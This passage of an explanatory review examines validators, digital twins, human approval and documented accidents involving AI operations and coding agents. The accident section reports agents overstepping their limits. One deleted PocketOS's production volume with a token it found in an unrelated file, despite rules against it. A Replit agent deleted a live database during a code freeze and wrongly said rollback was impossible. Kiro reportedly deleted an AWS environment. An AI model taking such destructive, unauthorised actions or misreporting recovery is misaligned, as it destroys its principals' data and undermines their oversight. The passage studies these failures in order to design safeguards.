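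The last column of the table depends heavily on how each study defined the request. Of Jouini's 14 remaining policy failures, 11 disappeared when the model could read the policy, which often required a particular name that the request did not mention. The other three came from faults in the benchmark. In the sample from Zhang and colleagues, 58.8% of templates contained every required resource, but only 25.2% also had all the required settings. An expert wrote those requirements, and some of the rejected templates may have been reasonable alternatives. These results are a reason for the shop to put rules such as checkout's minimum number of copies in the model's prompt as well as in the validator.

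Valid configurations can still be insecure, so security needs a separate check. Vargas and colleagues used Checkov, a scanner for unsafe settings, to compare valid configurations from the three commercial models. When the prompt didn't mention security, none of the configurations passed every test. With detailed security instructions, Claude Opus 4 passed 23.1% of the time and GPT-5.4 passed 1.4% of the time.

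Most of these models are older than the strongest now available, and the tasks involved writing new infrastructure, whereas an operations agent changes what already exists. *IaC-Guard-V* (2026) comes closer to that work by testing three models that tried to repair 50 faulty Terraform configurations. A repair counted as successful only if it parsed, removed the fault and broke nothing else. Every repair parsed, so checking syntax no longer distinguished good repairs from bad ones. All three models produced more successful repairs with a loop that returned the checker's findings than with either method that lacked this feedback. *SWE-InfraBench* (2026) also tests edits to existing code, and distinguishes edits that fit the codebase from edits that pass its tests.

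A closed action vocabulary with templates tested in advance avoids many of the errors in these trials. *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (2025) describes a compromise for changes that no template covers. The model writes a typed plan, and software compiles it into Terraform using a constrained decoder. The software then translates the Terraform back into a typed plan and compares the two plans, which can reveal a resource or connection lost along the way. The comparison would not catch an error in the original plan, such as a request for zero copies of checkout, because both versions would contain it.

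## Simulation trials of proposed actions

A dry run accepts a request for zero copies of checkout, but a simulation can catch the mistake by computing what happens to the orders. A digital twin tests a plan in four steps:

1. Software copies the current state of the real system into the simulation.
2. It runs the plan forward for a fixed period, called the horizon.
3. It goes back to the copied state and runs "do nothing" for the same period.
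4. It compares the two outcomes.

The "do nothing" run is necessary because a faulty system keeps changing even if nobody touches it. Suppose checkout receives 400 orders a minute, v42 fails on 9% of them and v41 on 0.4%, and a rollback replaces one copy a minute. Over 30 minutes, a twin would predict these losses:

| Plan | Orders lost if v42 is at fault | Orders lost if the bank's outage is at fault and lasts |
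|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Roll back to v41 | About 220 | 1,080 |
| Scale to zero copies | 12,000 | 12,000 |

In the second row, the shop loses about 190 orders during the ten-minute replacement, when on average half the orders still go to v42, and about 30 more afterwards.

The twin rules out zero copies whatever the cause. It favours the rollback only if its input specifies that v42 is at fault. Comparing the twin with past telemetry wouldn't show whether v42 is at fault, since both explanations predict the same 9% failure rate. The design in *From Detection to Action* makes this dependence on the assumed fault explicit by including the type of fault in every simulation request.

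### Twenty scenarios in a simulated plant

Vyas and Mercangöz tested how much a twin and other validators help an agent keep a plant running. Their agent, OperAItor, supervises the simulated acetone plant described earlier. Eight controllers hold levels, temperatures and pressures near their targets. Eleven automatic interlocks, six of which can shut the plant down, protect the equipment. The agent can't switch off an interlock. It proposes plans of at most three commands and can revise a rejected plan.

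In each of the 20 scenarios, the first fault occurs at minute 10, such as a failed pump, a leaking drum or a loss of cooling. Half the scenarios have one fault and half have two or three. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of them. In those 18, the simulation removes each fault, but no sooner than ten minutes after the plant would have stopped. The agent therefore doesn't have to repair the equipment, only to keep the plant running until the fault is gone.

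The experiment compared five configurations. The first executed any plan with the right format and permitted values. In the second, another call to the same language model judged the plan. The third used a digital twin. The fourth used the ADMIT gates T0–T3, which check evidence, hazard and authority, and the fifth added the simulation gate T4.

GPT-5 nano ran on two schedules. On the repeated schedule, it could make a new decision every five minutes as long as a fault was still detected. On the event-driven schedule, it decided once per fault episode and again only after a new top-priority alarm or pump failure. Three open models, Qwen3 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, ran only on the event-driven schedule. Each combination ran once, for a total of 500 agent runs.

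### How the twin and gate T4 decide

The twin configuration simulates each plan for 30 minutes. It accepts a plan at once if the disturbed measurements return to normal and stay there for at least two minutes, with no breach of a protective limit and no serious new alarm. If no plan achieves this, the software ranks the plans and "do nothing" by the following criteria, using each one only to break ties in those above it:

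```
1. The plant does not stop within 30 minutes
2. If it stops, it stops later
3. Fewer recovery targets remain unmet
4. The plant spends less time outside its acceptable region
5. The measurements end closer to their normal pattern
```

The software sends the best plan to the plant if that plan ranks above "do nothing", and schedules another decision for ten minutes later. The strict order has odd effects at the horizon. For example, a plan that stops the plant after 31 minutes counts as one that doesn't stop it.

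Gate T4 also simulates 30 minutes but applies a different rule. For each monitored quantity *v*, let *s* be its simulated value, *n* its normal value and *L* its protective limit. The safety margin is:

```
m_v = (L − s) / (L − n)    for an upper limit
m_v = (s − L) / (n − L)    for a lower limit

M = the smallest m_v of any quantity at any time in the 30 minutes

Reject the plan if it crosses a protective limit,
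or if M(plan) < M(do nothing) − 0.2
```

The margin is 1 at the normal value and 0 at the limit. The reactor's normal pressure is 3.0 bar, and its first protective limit is 4.0 bar. Suppose pressure is the quantity closest to its limit and would peak at 3.5 bar if the agent did nothing, which gives a margin of 0.5. T4 then requires a margin of at least 0.3, which is 0.2 below the margin for doing nothing. A plan that raises the peak to 3.75 bar has a margin of 0.25, so T4 rejects it. A plan with a peak of 3.65 bar has a margin of 0.35 and passes, although it is worse than doing nothing.

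T4 can also reject a plan that would help. Suppose the plant will stop in 12 minutes and a plan would delay the stop to 25 minutes. T4 rejects the plan because it still crosses a limit, whereas the twin configuration can send it and give engineers 13 more minutes.

### Plant stops and decision times

Each cell gives the number of scenarios out of 20 in which the plant stopped, followed by the average time per decision.

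| Model and schedule | No validation | Model as judge | Digital twin | T0–T3 | T0–T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated | 9 (21 s) | 11 (29 s) | 5 (167 s) | 5 (42 s) | 6 (143 s) |
| GPT-5 nano, event-driven | 7 (8 s) | 6 (20 s) | 7 (118 s) | 5 (28 s) | 7 (99 s) |
| Qwen3 8B, event-driven | 7 (66 s) | 7 (96 s) | 7 (336 s) | 8 (219 s) | 7 (398 s) |
| Mistral 7B, event-driven | 7 (76 s) | 7 (66 s) | 7 (405 s) | 7 (196 s) | 7 (361 s) |
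| Llama 3.2 3B, event-driven | 13 (138 s) | 15 (164 s) | 12 (109 s) | 7 (90 s) | 9 (191 s) |

On the event-driven schedule, most of the benefit for the three stronger models came from having an agent, with or without validation. Each model prevented 11 of the 18 stops without validation and between 10 and 13 with it.

Validation made a larger difference when GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes, perhaps because the model had more opportunities to make harmful changes. In a scenario with a slowly failing hydrogen valve, the unvalidated agent repeatedly cut the feed rate and changed the pressure target. The plant stopped at about minute 237, roughly 50 minutes after the simulation had removed the fault, because a drum in the distillation section had run low. An action chosen with the twin kept the plant running.

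The twin was useful mainly for choosing between imperfect plans. On the repeated schedule, it accepted the agent's first proposal in only 3% of decisions, so the results depended heavily on revisions and the ranking rule.

Llama's stops fell from 13 to 7 with gates T0–T3, probably for some reason other than the rejection of plans. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, the model did nothing without validation, but with the gates it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. Rejecting plans can't make an idle agent act, so the improvement may have come from the detailed record the agent had to fill in, the feedback, or the planner. The ADMIT configurations used a language model to draw up a planning brief, and the others may have used a rule-based planner.

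Adding T4 to the other gates increased the number of stops in three rows of the table and reduced it in one. T4 may have blocked actions that would have delayed a stop, but with one run per combination, chance could also explain these differences. Even the fall from nine stops to five on the repeated schedule is weak evidence. In the most favourable case, four scenarios stopped with the unvalidated agent but not with the twin, and none stopped only with the twin. If validation made no difference and each of these four scenarios were equally likely to favour either setup, all four would favour the same one one time in eight.

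The financial results add little to the stop counts because Vyas and Mercangöz assumed that each stop costs $20,000. The total saving they report for the twin on the repeated schedule, $260,000, is 13 prevented stops multiplied by that cost.

### A model as judge

The judge received the proposed commands, the plant's state, the diagnosis and the permitted limits. Its instructions were to check whether the plan addressed the suspected fault, moved the controls in the right direction and was proportionate. It had no simulation, so it had to reason from the description.

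Runs with the judge had two more stops than runs without validation in two rows of the table, one fewer in another and the same number in the other two. Vyas and Mercangöz report that on the repeated schedule the judge approved some plans that preceded a stop and rejected others that might have helped. Because the same model wrote and judged each plan, an error about how a controller works could lead it to propose a faulty plan and then approve it.

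The experiment tested only small models judging themselves, so it provides little evidence about a stronger or independent judge. Misra and colleagues allow a language model for qualitative analysis but don't use one as the main judge at any ADMIT gate. Their gates must give the same verdict whenever someone reruns them on the same record with the same settings.

### A valid command that hastened the stop

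The leaking-drum scenario shows how an action can pass a format check and still not solve the problem. The drum collects liquid from the top of the distillation column. It normally receives about 153 kilomoles (kmol) an hour, of which about 80 return to the column as reflux and 73 leave as product. The leak removes another 100. Even if the controller stops all product from leaving, the drum still loses about 27 kmol an hour with the other flows at their normal rates.

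The agent described earlier, which made the plant stop sooner by lowering the drum's target level, was GPT-5 nano without validation. Its command was valid because the interface accepts any target from 16 to 40 kmol, all above the level of about 10.6 kmol at which the plant stops. But a lower target makes the controller release more liquid from the drum. With the twin, the agent reduced the plant's throughput and raised the target temperature at the top of the column. The higher temperature target reduced the reflux, which kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

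Adding information to the prompt didn't reliably prevent such mistakes. In extra trials on six scenarios that GPT-5 nano had failed, Vyas and Mercangöz added operating manuals and process descriptions. In several trials, both GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini still proposed increasing reflux while the drum was draining.

### Four scenarios with no single remedy

In four scenarios, the condenser, which turns vapour from the column into liquid, loses most of its cooling. In one of them, this is the only fault. The condenser's effectiveness falls to 0.2. Its cooling valve is normally about 60% open, so opening it fully provides only about 0.2 / 0.6, or a third, of the normal cooling at the same temperatures. Pressure then builds up in the column or the drum runs out of liquid.

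In a separate analysis, software simulated individual actions in each scenario, including starting standby pumps, cutting throughput, venting gas, using emergency cooling and changing temperature targets. In these four scenarios, no single permitted action kept the plant within its limits, so the software escalated. The agents' own command list included "no action" but no command for calling a person.

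The analysis tested only one command at a time, but the agents could combine three, so it doesn't prove that a stop was unavoidable in the four cooling-failure scenarios. Most configurations did stop in these four, however, and also in three scenarios that involved the leaking drum. A configuration with seven stops may have stopped in exactly these seven scenarios. If so, and if the stops in the four cooling failures were unavoidable, even a perfect validator could have prevented only the other three.

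### A perfect twin and a stopped clock

The twin in these trials was an exact copy of the simulated plant. It used the same equations, started from the true state and included every active fault, even if the agent's diagnosis was wrong. In a real plant, the fault would have to be added to the twin. If the twin left out the leak, a lower drum target would look harmless, because the simulated level would settle at the new target, safely above the limit.

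Faulty sensors could make a real twin's results wrong in the same way. With the pressure sensor that reads 1.2 bar too low, a true pressure of 3.9 bar has a T4 margin of 0.1. A twin started from the sensor's reading would calculate a margin of 1.3, which would make the plant appear safer than in normal operation.

Even a perfect digital twin can miss harm that occurs after the simulation ends. Without an agent, nine of the 18 stops came more than 30 minutes after the first fault, so a 30-minute simulation started at that fault would not reach them. A longer simulation would cover more of them, but it would take longer to compute and give errors in an imperfect model more time to grow.

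The simulation also paused while the agent and the validator worked. Delay would have mattered in the scenario where the reflux pump fails, because the plant stops 6.9 minutes (414 seconds) after the failure. Mistral 7B with the twin averaged 405 seconds per decision. Even if an alarm had triggered that decision immediately, the standby pump would have had only nine seconds to take effect. With GPT-5 nano and the twin, it would have had almost five minutes.

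Simulation caused much of the delay. For GPT-5 nano on the event-driven schedule, it took about 117 of the 147 minutes that the twin configuration spent on decisions. A faster simulator or running candidate plans in parallel would help. The twin should also start each test from the state predicted for when the command arrives, which may be two minutes after the latest reading.

Vyas and Mercangöz leave imperfect twins and the passage of time during simulation to future work. *Twin* (2026) measures the error rate of an imperfect twin, but in the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, whose rules a player has to discover. The agent builds a program that simulates the game and must reproduce every move recorded so far before it plans with it. The real outcome still differed from the prediction on 20.1% of actions. Deliberate experiments made up 7.1% of all actions. Even if every experiment had produced a surprise,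 about 14% of the actions from simulated plans would still have gone differently than predicted. A twin that reproduces all past telemetry can therefore fail in a new situation, as incidents often are.

The game-playing agent halts when a prediction fails and uses the mismatch to correct its model. In all 31 cases where a previously mispredicted situation came up again, the corrected model predicted it correctly. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends similar monitoring in plants for actions that take time, such as a slow change of target, with software comparing real measurements to predicted ones throughout the action. Unlike in a turn-based game, a plant's state keeps changing after the agent halts, so engineers need to decide in advance which state the plant should hold or return to.

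### Networks and power grids

*Aether* (2026), by Auge, Betts and colleagues at the equipment maker Cisco and the telecoms company Swisscom, compares several ways to build a network twin. A mathematical model such as Batfish can cover a large network but doesn't represent traffic. A simulation also represents traffic. An emulation runs real router software and can reveal a manufacturer's quirks, but it needs far more computing power. A physical copy is the most faithful and the hardest to scale.

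One system uses language-model agents to plan and run tests of a proposed change on a digital twin of the network. People or other software write the change, and a person approves it. In trials on invented changes and past incidents from a large internet provider, the system detected every error in six to seven minutes. Replaying known incidents fairly tests whether the system would have caught them, but it can't show how often a change that passes in the twin would fail in the live network.

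A trial of recovery from cyberattacks comes closer to isolating the value of a digital twin. Gao, Li and Hammar (2026), in *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*, staged three attacks on an emulated network of five servers. A 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on past incidents writes free-form commands. The twin executes each command, and the planner discards any that fail. Emulation can test commands that no engineer has described in advance, unlike a validator based on written preconditions.

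The system recovered the network in about 90% of runs, with 50 runs for each attack. Four leading general models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each recovered it in less than 75% of runs. An earlier method, in which the model predicted the results of its commands without checking them in the twin, succeeded in between 50% and 65%.

These figures probably overstate the benefit for a real network, because Gao and colleagues measured recovery on the same twin they used to select the commands. A command that worked only because of an error in the twin would still have counted as a success. The reported recovery times leave out planning, text generation and checks in the twin, so they don't show how long an operator would wait.

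The twin also needs a model of the attack. The planner queries the language model ten times about which techniques the attacker is using, keeps those named in more than half the answers, and tests them in the twin to estimate how the attack could spread. Repetition removes occasional errors but not consistent ones. On recorded incidents, only 38% of the model's reports of privilege escalation (an attacker gaining greater access rights) were correct. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess about the attack makes planning less effective.

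Power-grid agents use a similar loop. *Grid-Agent* (2025) runs a plan on a separate copy of the network model, then checks that the original problems are gone and no new ones have appeared. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes GridDebugAgent, which changes a simulated grid, recalculates its power flows and repeats until voltages are within 5% of their nominal values and no line is overloaded. GridDebugAgent acts only on the simulated grid, so the trial tests whether a model can use the calculation, not whether the calculation matches a real grid. A power-flow calculation also gives only the steady state after an action, so a plan could pass even if it would cause a damaging disturbance before reaching that state.

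### Language models as simulators

An accurate digital twin takes time to build, so some researchers have a language model predict what an action would do. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), for example, trains a model to predict exactly what a Linux terminal would display after a command. An operations agent could use such a model to preview the output of a free-form command without running it.

Terminal output is a poor guide to what has changed. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) notes that deleting a file can alter the system without printing anything informative. A simulator could correctly predict the blank output and still miss that the file was the checkout service's only configuration. The simulator's prompt may also omit something that determines the result. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that the full state of a realistic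 system may not fit in one prompt.

Errors accumulate when each prediction becomes the starting point for the next. If a model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it predicts all the steps of a ten-step plan correctly about 60% of the time. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that models could not reliably simulate long sequences of actions on a computer, and proposed adding relevant tutorials to the prompt.

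A further difficulty arises when the agent chooses the plan with the best predicted result, because that plan may owe its rank to a prediction error. Suppose several plans are equally good and the simulator's errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The winning plan's result will then be overestimated, on average, by:

| Number of plans | Average overestimate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ |
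| 5 | 1.16σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |

*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) reports this pattern in Diplomacy, a board game with simultaneous moves. Without information about the other players' moves, the model predicted larger gains when it considered more options, but its actual gains hardly changed. More options did help when it had all the moves. An operations agent faces similar uncertainty about what engineers, customers and attackers will do while its plan runs. The selection effect applies to any imperfect twin, so a system that tests ten plans should require a larger predicted advantage over "do nothing" than one that tests two.

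In *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026), Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu use the model's predictions to decide when it needs outside help. For each of *N* possible responses to a cyberattack, the model predicts the remaining recovery time *T*. The software then calculates a consistency score:

```
consistency = exp(−β × the average of (T − mean T)²)
```

The constant β sets how quickly disagreement lowers the score. With β = 0.1, predictions of 10, 12 and 14 hours give a score of about 0.77, and predictions of 4, 12 and 20 hours give 0.01. If the score is above a threshold, the software picks the response with the shortest predicted time. Otherwise it tests that response in a digital twin or asks an expert, adds the result to the prompt and has the model try again.

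Hammar and colleagues prove a limit on how often the software accepts useless actions. They set the threshold using past cases in which the model's choice didn't speed up recovery. With 99 such cases and a limit of 5%, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. When the model's choice in a new case wouldn't speed up recovery either, the software accepts it at most 5% of the time. The proof assumes that the new case comes from the same distribution as the old ones, which may not hold for a new kind of attack. It doesn't limit how many useful actions the software holds back.

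The score can mislead because it compares predictions for different actions. If one response would take four hours and the others 20, accurate predictions differ widely and the software requests help, even though the choice is clear. The predictions may also be similar because all the responses rest on the same wrong diagnosis, in which case the software goes ahead. In experiments on four public datasets, the complete method shortened recovery by up to 30% compared with leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3. That figure includes the benefit of outside feedback, so it doesn't show that a language model can replace a digital twin.

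## Deployed systems and reported accidents

Systems in daily use encounter faults that no experimenter chose, but their owners publish few measurements. Of the 185 publications in Bilal and colleagues' survey of operations agents, only 28 directly evaluate a language model on network or IT work. Another 95 cover operational techniques that need not involve a language model, such as network verification, and 53 come from other fields. The remaining nine are standards or official guidance, which Bilal and colleagues accept as evidence that a duty exists, but not that fulfilling it makes a system safer.

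Thirteen of the 28 evaluations concern operational systems, and the rest are benchmarks, general frameworks and safety tests. The table sorts the 13 by what the system is allowed to do and where its developers evaluated it.

| What the system may do | Systems | Production or operational cases | Early live prototype | Benchmark or test system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and summarise | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
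| Investigate with tools | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Propose or make limited changes | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Six of the eight read-only systems have evidence from production, compared with one of the five that propose or make changes. Four of those five carried out some changes, mostly in test systems. Bilal and colleagues found no evaluation of the full sequence from proposal to rollback, and no independent assessment of any system's rollback.

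The five authors divided the screening and coding among themselves, and nobody independently repeated the work. When they audited their June 2026 version, they removed 14 of its 181 records, including a duplicate. With so few systems, reclassifying one could change "one in five" to "two in five". The survey also misses agents that companies run internally and don't describe publicly.

### What companies have documented

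Microsoft sells Azure SRE Agent, an operations agent for systems on its cloud. It works largely with free-form commands. According to Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, the agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool that its account's permissions allow, except those that delete or remove something and those for the service that stores passwords and keys, which Microsoft blocks. Before making a change, the agent checks for management locks, which administrators use to protect resources. A log records each action, its trigger and its result.

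Blocking particular commands leaves anything the designers didn't list possible, which is the reverse of a closed action vocabulary. For example, setting the checkout service to zero copies is an update, so a block on deletions wouldn't stop it. Microsoft's examples of permitted commands include one that creates role assignments, which give accounts new rights. An agent whose account may assign roles could widen access to a system without deleting anything.

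Whether a person has to approve a change depends on both the agent's permissions and its run mode, as Microsoft sets out:

| Agent's own permissions | Run mode | What happens before a change |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Review | An administrator approves or denies it |
| Sufficient | Autonomous | Nothing; the agent acts and reports afterwards |
| Insufficient | Either | The agent asks an administrator to lend it their permissions |

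A new agent starts in Review mode with read-only access. However, incident response plans and scheduled tasks default to Autonomous, according to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, although the same guide recommends Review for production incidents. In October 2025, Microsoft announced that by default the agent never changes Azure resources without explicit human approval. The defaults may have changed since then, but the announcement is also consistent with the Autonomous default while the agent has read-only access, because it must then ask for permission before any change. Once a team gives the agent's account the right to make changes, the agent makes them without asking under any response plan left on the default setting.

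Review mode also covers only infrastructure, so the agent can send emails, post messages and query outside data sources without approval. Customers can restrict these actions with rules for individual tools or with hooks, which Microsoft's *Agent Hooks* describes as custom checks that can allow or deny a tool call, or ask a person about it. A customer could use a hook to run its own validator before each command.

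*Announcing general availability for the Azure SRE Agent* (Jain, 2026) reports that Microsoft runs more than 1,300 of these agents on its own services, and that they have mitigated over 35,000 incidents and save more than 20,000 engineering hours a month, or about 15 hours per agent. These figures come from Microsoft, which sells the product. They show that engineers use it heavily, but not how many of the incidents would have ended without the agent or how many of its repairs made matters worse.

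Meta manages its networks with Confucius, a framework that uses several language-model agents. It has been in use for at least two years and in more than 60 applications. Confucius connects to existing tools for validating network changes and adds its own checks against regressions. Long use by many teams suggests that the framework is helpful, but it doesn't show how many bad changes those checks stop.

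*Intent-based System Design and Operation* (2025) describes how Microsoft's *LLexus* uses language-model agents to turn a troubleshooting guide, a kind of runbook, into an executable plan that runs when a new incident occurs. Engineers can inspect the plan before an incident occurs, but it will lack whatever the guide leaves out. These guides are often long and uneven in quality, and they depend on knowledge that experienced engineers never wrote down. For example, a guide to rolling back checkout that predates v42 would not mention the new format for stored orders. *StepFly* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a later Microsoft system for automating these guides, aimed at diagnosis.

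The most specific field results come from data centres. *First Demonstration of Multi-Agent LLM System for Million-Scale Optical Link Management* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that manage faults across millions of optical links, the fibre connections between machines. Several of the researchers work at Baidu, a Chinese technology company. On ten weeks of field data, the system achieved an F1 score of 97.7%, and the researchers report over 60% fewer fault incidents. F1 combines the share of flagged links that are faulty with the share of faulty links that the system flags. If both shares were 97.7% and 1,000 links were faulty, the system would miss 23 of them and flag 23 healthy ones.

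Those 23 false alarms would do little harm if an engineer inspected each link, but more if software disconnected links automatically, so the score alone isn't enough to judge whether automatic action is safe. The fall in incidents is closer to what an operator wants to know. It would be most convincing if compared with results from similar links that engineers managed in the usual way during the same ten weeks, because replacing old hardware can also reduce faults.

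### Approval as a check

Review mode works only if an administrator notices a bad proposal, and there is little evidence on how often people do. None of the 28 direct evaluations in the survey by Bilal and colleagues is mainly a long-term study of the people who work with these agents.

Microsoft's example of an approval shows why approving an agent's actions is hard. At 3:47 a.m., an alert reports high memory use on a production service. The agent finds that memory use has climbed to 94% over about two hours and that nobody has released new code recently. It proposes a restart, noting that one resolved a similar problem in January. An administrator approves, memory use falls to 42%, and the agent declares the incident resolved.

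A restart would lower memory use without fixing a leak, as with the payment release that slowly fills its memory. The January incident could be an earlier symptom of the same leak, but the agent cites it as a reason to restart again. An engineer woken by the alert sees two buttons and a tidy summary written by the same model that chose the repair, and may be less likely than a well-rested one to ask why memory was rising.

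Microsoft advises customers to begin with Review mode, watch the proposals for two to four weeks, and switch to Autonomous for the patterns they always approve. That is a sensible order, but a few weeks provide limited evidence about rare errors. If a share *p* of proposals is bad and an administrator recognises every bad one, the chance of seeing *n* good proposals in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that remains reasonably plausible after *n* clean approvals:

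```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n = 20     p ≈ 14%
n = 60     p ≈ 4.9%
n = 300    p ≈ 1.0%
```

Even after an administrator has approved 20 proposals in a row without finding a bad one, as many as 14% of the system's proposals could still be bad. If the administrator recognises only half of the bad proposals, that upper limit doubles to 28%. A restart may be harmless enough to allow despite this uncertainty, but a change to stored data is not.

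A second reviewer helps if the two people check different things. Suppose each misses 20% of bad plans. If their errors are independent, only 4% get past both. If both rely on a model's summary that leaves out the decisive fact, the share could stay close to 20%. To reduce this risk, the second reviewer can start from the telemetry and the list of changes, and read the model's explanation last.

Operators can measure how often reviewers miss errors by having software occasionally add a plan with a known error to the queue, disable its execution, and record whether anyone approves it. Even 50 such plans would give a rough estimate. They would also make reviewers more alert, since bad plans would no longer be rare.

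### The deleted volume at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental companies. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database.

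To do this, the agent searched for a token, a stored credential that lets software use a service. It found one in an unrelated file and sent a single request to Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS. The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. PocketOS restored a backup that was three months old and began reconstructing later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

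Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the request carried a valid token and that Railway's API carried it out immediately, with no way to undo it. Railway later recovered all the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported.

The two accounts differ on the backups and the token. Crane, writing about 30 hours after the deletion, believed it had also destroyed the volume's backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups appear unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate copies for disaster recovery. Since Railway recovered the data, some copy must have survived, but PocketOS couldn't access it when its customers needed it.

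Crane also claims that every Railway token has full power. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, though he concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which to choose. Both have a point. The narrower tokens are limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, and PocketOS had created the token involved to manage web domains. If those domains belonged to the live system, a token limited to that system could still have deleted its database. The safest token would have allowed only changes to domains, but Abdelwahab mentions such detailed permissions only for OAuth, which is meant for outside applications.

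A schema check would not have stopped the deletion, because the request was well formed, the volume existed and the token was valid. An action vocabulary without deletion would have stopped it only if the agent had no other way to reach Railway, but this agent had a command line and could read files containing credentials. Railway already offered a connection for agents with a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens, but the agent called an older interface directly instead. Even a permitted tool can act on the wrong project, so Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

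Instructions did not stop the agent. Crane reports that both Cursor's built-in rules and his own project's rules told it not to run destructive commands. He rightly concludes that such rules are advice, and that the service receiving the request has to enforce the limit. Among other measures, he suggests making the caller type the volume's name before a deletion. An agent can look up and type the name, so his alternative of sending a message to a person through another channel is safer.

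A delay before permanent deletion might have been enough by itself to save the data, because Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. Railway already held volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours, and it has now extended this to deletion requests from programs. The same delay would not save a database that nobody opens until the end of the month.

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent for an explanation, and it listed the rules it had broken. He treats this list as a confession, but a model's account of its own failure may not describe what led to the command. The record of the request and the token's permissions are better evidence of what failed.

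### The code freeze at Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was testing Replit's coding agent during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the live system. The software apparently didn't enforce the freeze. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

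Most of the details come from Lemkin's social media posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, which he called unacceptable. Lemkin confirmed in a post reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback worked, although the agent had said it was impossible.

A validator could have enforced the freeze by blocking every change until a person lifted it. Masad instead announced a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking their live system. This mode separates proposing changes from executing them, which an instruction in a prompt can't do reliably.

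Replit also began automatically separating development databases from production ones. For a coding agent, this is the stronger measure, because an agent without production credentials can't delete production data even if it misjudges the task. It helps an operations agent less. The checkout agent needs some production access to repair the live system, so limits on its individual actions have to protect that system.

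### Amazon's disputed interruption

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had suffered a 13-hour interruption in mid-December after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. GeekWire covered the report, which relied on unnamed sources, alongside Amazon's public reply. An AWS spokesperson confirmed to Reuters that an interruption had occurred, but Amazon disputes its cause and scale.

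| Point | Financial Times, citing unnamed employees and other sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Kiro chose to delete an environment and create it again | A user had misconfigured a role, which could happen with any tool |
| Extent | A system used by customers was interrupted for 13 hours | One cost-tracking service, in one of 39 regions; no customer inquiries |
| Second incident | Another outage involved an AI tool | None at AWS |

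The Decoder identifies the tool in the alleged second incident as Amazon Q Developer. An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that this event happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the dispute is partly about which Amazon business was involved.

The two explanations of the December interruption can both be true. A role determines what an account can do, and whoever uses the account chooses among those actions. In its written reply, Amazon doesn't address whether Kiro chose to delete the environment. An engineer with the same role could also have deleted it, as Amazon argues. Judging how much Kiro contributed would require knowing how often engineers with that role would have made the same choice, and nobody has published such a comparison.

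The role of human approval is also unclear. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* quotes a spokesperson as saying that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. According to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, a news aggregator's summary and therefore a weak source, changes by Kiro normally need sign-off from two people, but in this case it had its operator's permissions. If so, the most direct fix would have been to give the agent a separate account with fewer rights. Amazon has since required peer review for production access, which could catch an overly broad role but is not a review of each plan that uses that access.

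If the Financial Times account is right, the plan also shows a weakness in checking only preconditions and the final state. Deleting an environment and recreating it can end in the desired state, so the plan would pass both checks even though the service doesn't exist in between. A rule that a working copy must serve customers after every step would reject the plan. A preview listing the deletions would also help if a person or a separate program had to accept the list before the agent continued.

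### What nobody has counted

A failure rate can't be calculated from these accidents without a count of the tasks that ended safely. A report of a deleted database would be equally alarming whether the agent does this once in a thousand tasks or once in ten million. Microsoft's 35,000 mitigated incidents can't substitute for the missing count, because they come from a different product with different permissions.

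Which accidents become known also depends on who reports them. The losses at PocketOS and Replit became public because the affected customers wrote about them. People inside or close to Amazon told the press about the interruption there two months after it happened, and Amazon says no customer had asked about it. An accident that affects only internal systems may never become public.

Accidents that a check prevented are even harder to find. When a validator blocks a deletion, it leaves a line in a log. Counting those lines would overstate the benefit, because some blocked plans would have been harmless and an agent may submit the same bad plan several times. To estimate how much damage the validator prevents, a company could take a random sample of blocked plans, remove repeats and run them on a copy of the system. It could publish the results alongside the number of plans that agents proposed,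 executed and reversed for each action type.

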